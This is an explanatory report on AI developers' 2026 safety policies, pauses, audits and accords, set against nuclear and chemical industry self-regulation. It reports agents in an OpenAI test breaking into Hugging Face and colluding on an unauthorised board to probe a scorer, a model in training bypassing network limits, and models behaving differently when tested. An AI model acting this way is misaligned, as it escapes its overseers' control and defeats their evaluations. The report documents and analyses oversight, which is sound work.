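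Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was stricter until February 2026. Under version 2.2, in force from May 2025, the company could deploy a model only if its capabilities were well short of the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic dropped this unconditional promise, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. Its promise to delay a model that passes the research threshold now applies only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. In the second case, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

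Neither promise applies if Anthropic has a close and careless rival, which is when the competitive pressure to release hastily is strongest. The company says it would still strongly consider a pause. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If their main justification for going ahead is that competitors pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. This is a real check, but the board can change the policy itself after consulting the trustees, without needing their approval.

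The change divided people who follow the company. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not keep, but warns that competitors may use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, points out that the company had always been able to revise its key commitments and had said so, but concedes that outsiders could easily have thought the policy was binding.

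### Tests that settle less and less

Companies can also loosen a framework by changing what counts as crossing a threshold. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy up to May 2026, and the July revision was the ninth. In the policy's first year, the company finished one round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led to rushed and poorer testing. In May 2025, about a week before first applying a stricter set of safeguards, the company narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Each change had a plausible reason, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision fixes a flaw in the policy or just makes it easier for the company to comply.

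The tests have become harder to interpret. In February 2026 Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was getting difficult and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that recent models can also notice when they are being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's current policy therefore relies on a well-argued case that a model is safe instead of a pass mark on a fixed test. This is probably better science, but it gives decision-makers more room to persuade themselves that a model is safe.

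Anthropic has also made promises that are easier to check. It publishes safety goals with target dates, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. One was to build an automated system that finds ways around its safeguards against biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that, by the company's own assessment, it met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

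### How well companies have kept their promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the White House, including outside testing before release and protection of model weights, and nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights the average was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero.

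A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it also scores zero, so these figures measure disclosure better than conduct. This distinction matters less than it seems for a promise made to the public, because outsiders can't rely on a safeguard they can't see.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published by then, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent. Hardly any company had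 quantified the risk it would accept or specified which capabilities would make it pause development.

The standard is demanding, and it measures a company's written rules, not whether the company follows them. Both studies also predate the events of 2026. Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments, but the February revision of its safety rules is hard to reconcile with the promise not to develop a model whose risks it cannot contain.

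Rost compares voluntary commitments with five other arrangements, including US regulation of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act. He considers the commitments the weakest institutional design of the six, yet the one that governs the most capable systems. He notes that the ratings are his own judgment.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' models and data. About 700 agents took part, according to METR, a nonprofit that investigated the incident. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. OpenAI's rule for High models mainly concerns release, but these agents did their damage during a test.

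OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company immediately stopped its most capable models from running code or using tools with internet access in its research systems, then restored these uses one at a time. It also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. It now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the work. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers.

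Meanwhile, OpenAI was testing a new model, Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. The company then added monitoring and kept many of Astra's workloads paused until they met stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework worked as designed in this case, because the possibility of a Critical rating was enough to trigger safeguards during development.

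OpenAI nevertheless began releasing the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, two days later, in a version that refuses advanced requests for help with cyberattacks. In November it gave a small group of vetted customers a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, that it also rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that, according to OpenAI, its researchers had used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, which the browser's maker has begun to fix. A Critical rating affects how and to whom OpenAI releases a model, but does not prevent its release.

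On 20 September a model in training bypassed OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited internet access. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that can cut off a research workload within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, defends that decision and the pauses as part of a system in which staff must make a documented case for safety throughout training.

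In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, and in a post of 31 August it said it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company told securities regulators it had met its research threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, having said a day earlier that its newest released model probably fell short. The announcement, nine days before Anthropic's shares began trading, was candid but did not oblige the company to stop. OpenAI was so close behind that Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up.

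On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, from November to January. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that he called this a precaution and said no incident or well-founded concern had prompted it, and that the company moved dozens of staff from building models to security and monitoring. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. According to a Russian report, The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*, the company is also testing a rule against using a new frontier model to develop stronger ones for its first 14 days, except in safety research. The delay went further than thezvi had expected from the prospectus.

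The slowdown is still modest. In an interview quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, Amodei compared it to driving at 90 miles per hour in a car that could do 200. If a company normally takes six months to build a model, a six-week delay stretches that to seven and a half months, which in his comparison would be like driving at 160. Moving staff to safety work may slow development further, but WPXI also reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before.

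### Why companies may want a joint slowdown but not slow down alone

Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise is an example of the prisoner's dilemma, an old problem in game theory. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose companies A and B share a market worth $100 billion. If they develop at the same pace, each earns $50 billion. If one races while the other slows down, the racer earns $80 billion and the other earns $20 billion. Racing may also cause a disaster that hurts both, with an expected cost to each company of $15 billion if one races and $30 billion if both do.

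| Invented payoffs in billions of dollars (A first, then B) | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 50, 50 | 5, 65 |
| A races | 65, 5 | 20, 20 |

If B slows down, A gets 65 by racing and 50 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 20 by racing and 5 by slowing down. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Each ends up with 20, although each would have had 50 if both had slowed down.

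A government can discourage AI companies from racing by penalising any that do. Racing is always worth 15 billion more to a company than slowing down, so an expected penalty above 15 billion makes slowing down the better choice, and each company can expect the other to reach the same conclusion. If the authorities catch only one in four companies that race, the fine has to exceed 60 billion. A power to inspect companies and stop a training run may therefore work better than a fine.

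Companies might also slow down without a government if they face the same choice repeatedly. If each slows down for as long as the other does, and races forever once the other has raced, a company that races first gains 15 billion once and loses 30 billion in every later round. It will keep slowing down if it values each round at more than a third of the one before. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is a strategy of this kind. But the strategy works only if each company can see what the other is doing, and if a lead in one round does not decide the contest. AI that speeds up AI research could well make an early lead decisive.

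The dilemma also depends on how much danger the companies see. Suppose the expected cost of a disaster to each company were 35 billion if one raced and 60 billion if both did. A would then get 50 billion by slowing down alongside B and only 45 billion by racing alone. If B raced, A would still race, because it would lose 10 billion instead of 15 billion. Under these assumptions, reliable information about the other company might be enough to sustain a slowdown.

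In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) believes that the rewards for caution are larger than such examples suggest. He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies soon take an interest in the practice. Investors did not obviously punish the November delay either. HuffPost Greece cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic's shares rose 8 per cent, though one day's share price can move for many reasons. Amodei does not think reputation is enough, and wants legislation to govern the pace. He rejects a full stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. A national rule does not bind foreign developers, so the table describes only companies that the same government can regulate.

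If a common rule would leave both companies 30 billion better off, they ought to lobby for one. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Common Dreams, doubts that Anthropic is doing so. He argues that the only federal bill the company had supported would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when it threatened imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei now promises to make strong legislation one of his priorities, and it should be easy to check whether he keeps that promise once there is a bill. Even a rule that both companies liked might be too weak for everyone else, because the table includes only the companies' own losses.

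### Self-restraint or damage control

The pauses were costly, and OpenAI says the new security work caused great expense and delay. GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a company restraining itself, because OpenAI found the fault in its own tests and held the model back before customers could use it. Anthropic's November delay is nearly as good an example, since it followed no particular accident. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi), reports Amodei's list of earlier sacrifices, which includes delaying the model Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these sacrifices were expensive, but thinks that other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

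OpenAI's pauses in July and September look more like damage control. Both followed a breach of its own restrictions, and in July the victim was another company. The September breach came about a month after OpenAI had described its stronger barriers between risky work and the internet. A framework is supposed to identify the danger before a breach occurs, but until July OpenAI's did not ensure that someone was monitoring every model that used tools.

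No pause so far has tested what a company does when caution means losing to a competitor. OpenAI's pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, and Anthropic paused some of its training the same summer, so neither lost much ground to the other. On this evidence, companies can stop quickly after an obvious failure, and sometimes stop without one. It is still unknown whether they would hold back for six months over an uncertain danger. If Anthropic extended its delay beyond January while OpenAI released a better model, the case for relying on self-restraint would be much stronger.

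The companies also decide when a pause ends. On 28 August, OpenAI judged for itself that it was safe to restart its largest training run, and Anthropic will make the same judgment about its next model in January.

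## Outside auditors and evaluators

OpenAI restarted its largest training run in August 2026 without needing anyone outside the company to agree that it was safe. Outside auditors and evaluators could give a second opinion by checking a developer's models or conduct and reporting what they find. In the autumn of 2026, the leading American developers promised to work with them.

### What an outside check consists of

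An outside audit or evaluation starts with an agreement on which models, dangers and time period it will cover. The outsiders then need access to the models and often to the company's records. They run tests, read documents, interview staff and write up their findings. Someone has to make sure the company fixes the faults they find, and someone decides how much of the findings the public may read. A company that controls just one of these steps can spoil the whole check, for instance by giving the outsiders an old model to test.

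METR ran an unusually broad check early in 2026, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating developer supplied its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning they write out before answering, and described how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, let the companies decide which non-public facts it could disclose, and then published a joint report. It intends to repeat the exercise periodically rather than wait for releases, which makes sense because a model can do damage before its release, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

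Checking a model is different from checking a company. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), testers usually give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses to learn what it can do or to catch it misbehaving. Checking a company means finding out whether it followed its own rules. For example, an auditor might check whether staff ran the tests in the company's safety framework and whether the right person approved the release. A company that follows every rule may still release a dangerous model because the rules are weak, and one that breaks its rules may release a harmless model by luck.

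Outsiders can also examine a company's argument that its model is safe. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* considers whether Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gave enough evidence for its claims about automated research. Some of the evidence, such as a survey of how staff used the models, was not public. For a 2025 review, Anthropic had given METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this kind of work confirmation and distinguishes it from assessments in which outsiders use their own methods. A reviewer who only checks the developer's work may miss dangers the developer didn't look for.

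The science of testing models is weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that test results reveal little about how a model will behave in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, added that results become less reliable as evaluators move from one model to many interacting agents. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many older tests are also out of date because they treated models like chatbots.

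Checking whether a company followed its own rules is often easier. Without any new science, an auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have discovered before July that the company was not monitoring every training run in which models used tools.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let in two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from Redwood. They made three visits totalling six days, the first lasting two days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it is not neutral, but its account of the team's difficulties is based largely on what the researchers wrote.

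METR's report of 26 August gave the public much more detail about the attack. About 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. METR also examined the agents' reasoning and concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Hugging Face could see the break-in on its own systems, but only OpenAI had records of what the agents had written to one another beforehand.

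To read 70,000 messages in six days, each of the three people on the team would have had to read almost 3,900 a day, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. The report described these agents as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote that their output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, and that he lacked good ways to oversee many AI agents working together. The report's account of how the attack unfolded is therefore more trustworthy than any assurance that the agents involved in the attack did nothing else.

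The team also examined only one incident. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested the claim yet. If it is even partly right, the team saw a small part of the problem and, unlike a state in a lawsuit, had no legal means of demanding information about the rest.

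Outsiders depend heavily on employees to tell them where to look. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that they had been closely involved with METR's report. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this. Even if it is right about the three, its remaining staff may become more guarded with the next evaluators.

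### The White House Accord and its four layers

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text, which sets out four "layers of controls and audits":

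1. **Internal controls.** Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The controls cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems or gaining unintended access to them.
2. **An internal checking team.** A team inside the company makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
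3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
4. **An independent board committee.** Some of the company's directors oversee the controls, receive reports from the internal team and the outsiders, and ensure that the company deals with the problems they find.

The layers follow a sensible order, and the internal controls apply during training, which is when OpenAI's agents escaped. But the external auditor's task is narrow. The company decides what its controls are for, so an auditor could truthfully report that far too weak controls operate as intended. None of the four layers requires anyone to publish the auditor's findings.

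The accord also leaves open who the auditor will be. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. The companies are to meet regularly to work out standards among themselves. The accord sets no penalty for ignoring it, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new legal duties, although Trump called it "morally binding". It relies on the internal team and the board committee to make sure the company fixes any faults. The team works for the company, and at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg can choose every director who might sit on the committee.

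The signatories accepted that it may make sense to write the four layers into law as the technology develops. That gives legislators a useful argument, because companies that have called these audits critical to a safe future will find it awkward to oppose a law requiring them. The companies could still argue about every detail the accord leaves open.

The first steps under the accord were mostly administrative. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Counted from the announcement, the deadline is 1 February 2027. Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) reported in mid-October that the task force had adopted its charter.

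On 3 December officials and the six companies met and agreed on dates. By the end of the month each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet and review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carries a Reuters report. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. The accord sets no penalty for missing a date, though doing so would be embarrassing for the company.

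### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with nearly the access of an employee, so she can follow a model through training and ask about things that would never appear in a finished product. Dario Amodei promised on 12 September that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman quickly promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei said that the evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control".

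In the negotiations that followed, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published as late as 5 October, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, and they discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work. The worry is reasonable, but the details a company most wants to hide from competitors, such as how it trained a model, may be the ones an evaluator needs to judge the risk. Anthropic replied that Reuters' account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

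Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company has begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR will publish its risk assessments. Six METR employees have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or its practices. It can insist on narrow redactions, but METR can publicly challenge those without revealing the redacted material.

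Other evaluators get much less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information than those in the lowest and can publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redactions. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the lowest tier by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom afterwards, so SecureBio has some reason not to offend the company.

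OpenAI followed on 16 November with four groups. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the arrangements as a pilot.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; narrower than METR's own proposal |
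| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for bad behaviour after training | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work with OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise sets out in advance what the group expects to publish and the conditions its staff will work under.

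thezvi welcomes the pilots but finds that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages on Slack, and their access is nothing like an employee's. None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety rules, which thezvi regards as an embedded evaluator's main job. OpenAI presented the pilots as support for its commitments under the accord, whose third layer is easier to satisfy than Altman's promise.

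By early December, Anthropic had one group of embedded evaluators on roughly the terms it had promised, while OpenAI had agreed to limited studies. Google, Meta and xAI had signed only the accord, which does not mention employee-like access. Anthropic could end METR's access without breaking any law.

### Proposals to give private checkers public authority

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license private regulators and require every AI company to buy regulation from one of them. The government would set the results it wants. The private regulators would write detailed rules to achieve them, inspect their customers and compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would supervise the regulators and withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the results.

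The companies would pay the private regulators, and a bad regulator would lose its business. People harmed by a model would still bear their own losses unless they could recover them in court. The scheme is attractive because a private firm can pay for scarce experts and change its rules faster than a ministry can.

The weakness of letting developers choose among private regulators is that they will prefer a lenient one, so the government has to detect leniency from the results. It can do this for common harms such as car crashes. But if a disaster may happen once or never, a lax regulator could look as good as a strict one for years. The government would have to judge regulators by near misses and the quality of their inspections, which would require many of the experts it had hoped to leave to the market.

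The 2025 text of California's Senate Bill 813 would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models for renewable three-year terms. Applicants would have to explain how they would deal with dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape control. The attorney general could revoke a designation, for instance if the body lost its independence from the industry. Developers would choose whether to seek a certificate, and would presumably pay for it.

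A certificate under that bill is valuable because it helps a developer defend against lawsuits over injury or property damage. In its milder form, the protection is a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which the injured person can try to rebut. Victims therefore bear some of the losses when a certificate is wrong. The protection also gives the developer less reason to prevent accidents, because it would lose less from them. That might be a fair exchange for rigorous inspections, but it is a poor one if the certifier is competing for customers.

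Assembly Bill 1405, in its 2025 text, would create a state register where AI auditors enrol and where people can report an auditor's misconduct. Enrolled auditors would have to explain their findings fully to the company they audit and could not knowingly make misleading statements. The company would still choose and pay its auditor, and the bill would not change who bears the loss when a model causes harm. A public record of complaints would help careful buyers avoid the worst firms, although enrolment would not prove that an auditor is competent.

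If the law required frontier developers to insure against the harm they cause, insurers would have a financial reason to evaluate models accurately. Developers would pay the premiums, but an insurer that misjudged a model would have to compensate the victims up to the limit of the policy. State insurance regulators would license the insurers, as they do now. Insurers could charge careless developers more, demand inspections or refuse to cover a model. American insurers began inspecting steam boilers in the nineteenth century because an explosion cost them far more than an inspector.

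The sums are much less favourable for catastrophic AI risk. In the earlier example, a safety measure that cuts the probability of disaster by 0.1 percentage points costs the company 3 billion dollars more than it gains. An insurer with a policy limit of 50 billion dollars would save an average of 0.001 × 50 billion, or 50 million, so it could offer a discount of about that size, leaving the company almost 3 billion short. If the company would still lose its own trillion dollars in a disaster, the policy would have to cover 3 trillion to close the gap. The broker Aon estimates that the world's reinsurers had a little over 700 billion dollars of capital in 2025.

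Governments already deal with a similar problem in nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act, American reactor operators buy private insurance and must contribute to a shared fund if any operator has an accident that exceeds that coverage. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about losses above that. The shared fund gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety, which might be useful among a handful of AI developers. Victims or taxpayers bear any losses beyond the limit, and insurance gives nobody a financial reason to prevent those losses. Insurance therefore seems best suited to serious but survivable accidents, though it may also prevent some larger ones that have the same causes.

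### Paying, finding and judging the auditors

An auditor that depends on a company for income has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it, yet it directly pays Accenture, its first named embedded evaluator. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business at a developer should evaluate it. Some nonprofits would use their own money, but they would still depend on the developer because it could refuse them access for future evaluations.

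There is good evidence that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make them more honest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Those auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. In that group, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent and the factories cut their pollution.

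The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot prove that assignment alone would be enough. It also relied on chimney readings that a second inspector could repeat. Much of a compliance audit can be rechecked in the same way, because another team can go back to the logs and see whether the monitoring was on. A verdict that a model would never deceive its developer can't be checked this way, since two honest teams could disagree and nobody could tell which was right.

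The shortage of qualified people will take longer to solve. A handful of small organisations do most of this work, and METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. One proposal in the October negotiations would have barred evaluators at one developer from working at another at the same time. It might protect secrets, but it would worsen the shortage and prevent anyone from comparing the two companies. Large consultancies such as Accenture can supply more staff, but are more likely to have other business with the developers. Steady public money would help small groups train people without relying on developers or donors. AI tools may eventually do more of the reading, though the Hugging Face investigation is a warning against trusting them yet.

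Agreement on a standard is also some way off, although parts of one exist. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and that they disclose redactions and limits on access. A public authority could adopt those terms quickly because they concern how an audit works, not how dangerous a model is. To keep developers from choosing the questions as well as the auditor, it could then add a short list of facts for every auditor to verify, starting with whether the company ran the tests and monitoring it had promised.

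The same authority could collect a levy from developers, assign auditors from a list of qualified groups and send a second team to repeat part of the work. Developers would still pay, but could no longer reward a friendly auditor with another contract. An administration that favours self-policing could fill the list with undemanding firms, so the law would have to set the qualifications and require publication. The accord gives the White House no power to do any of this. Illinois has gone further by legally requiring outside audits, but a company required to hire an auditor can still choose which one unless the law prevents it.

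## Self-regulation in nuclear power, chemicals, aviation and auditing

Other industries tried private oversight long before AI developers did. American nuclear operators have inspected one another for decades, chemical companies wrote a common code for themselves, Boeing's employees certified parts of Boeing's aircraft, and the big accounting firms reviewed each other's work. In each case, a public authority had some power over the companies but was not always willing or able to use it.

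### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter's commission on the accident wanted strict public standards, but it also wanted the industry to set and police its own. That December the nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose board consists mainly of the utilities' chief executives. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry.

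At the time of that study, INPO sent about 20 people to each nuclear site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for a single inspection. They spent two weeks at the site and several more preparing and writing up their findings. INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president showed all the grades to the 26 chief executives in a private room, where anyone whose plant had received a 4 had to explain himself on the spot. One executive quoted in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) called this "management by embarrassment".

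The utilities' mutual insurer also charged less for sites with good grades, and it required its customers to belong to INPO or prove that they had equivalent oversight. No utility ever tried to leave INPO. INPO could not legally close a plant, but it reported serious problems to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could.

From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job, and the owner's response did not satisfy them. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner proposed a restart plan, an industry panel convened by INPO criticised the plan and the management so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

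INPO kept most of its work secret. At first it sent its reports to the whole industry, but the inspectors softened their wording to spare the chief executives. INPO's chief executive told the oil spill commission that discussions became more candid once only the plant's owner received the report. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a review by Congress's audit office, found that the NRC did not routinely rely on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But about 12 times in two years, the NRC issued no safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry, and the public could not see INPO's warnings.

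The NRC had critics too. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, takes its title from an NRC official's 1987 complaint that the agency had given in to the industry. Private inspection can make it easier for a public regulator to relax its own oversight.

American reactors produced less than half of their maximum possible output in the early 1970s and almost 91 per cent in 2010. Unplanned shutdowns became less common after Three Mile Island, and the risk fell most at the plants that had been worst. Taylor and Wolak give INPO much of the credit but also list other causes, such as fewer and larger companies running the plants and new pricing rules that rewarded owners for keeping them running.

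The absence of another meltdown is only weak evidence that INPO reduced the risk. About 100 reactors running for 30 years amount to 3,000 reactor-years. If the probability of a meltdown were 1 in 3,000 per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none would still be (1 − 1/3,000)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. We therefore cannot tell from the record whether INPO cut the risk to a tenth of that level or left it unchanged.

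### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public trust in the chemical industry fell. In 1989 the industry's American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, required its members to join a programme called Responsible Care. It consisted of ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. Companies set their own targets and reported their own progress. The association could expel members, but a decade later it had expelled none for failing to meet the codes.

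King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using federally required reports of toxic emissions. They added up each facility's emissions of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, and subtracted the emissions they estimated for a facility of the same size in the same line of business. The difference was the facility's score, so a positive score meant that it was dirtier than its peers. A company improved if the average score of its facilities, weighted by their size, fell from one year to the next.

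Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox used a method that removes lasting differences between companies, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. They found no benefit from membership with either method. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, so a careless member could point to progress made by others.

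King and Lenox think the programme acted as a "smoke screen" that made careless companies look like careful ones. Lenox (2004) discusses three related problems in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*. Bad performers may join to improve their image (adverse selection), members may relax once they have joined (moral hazard), and companies may leave the costly work to others (free riding).

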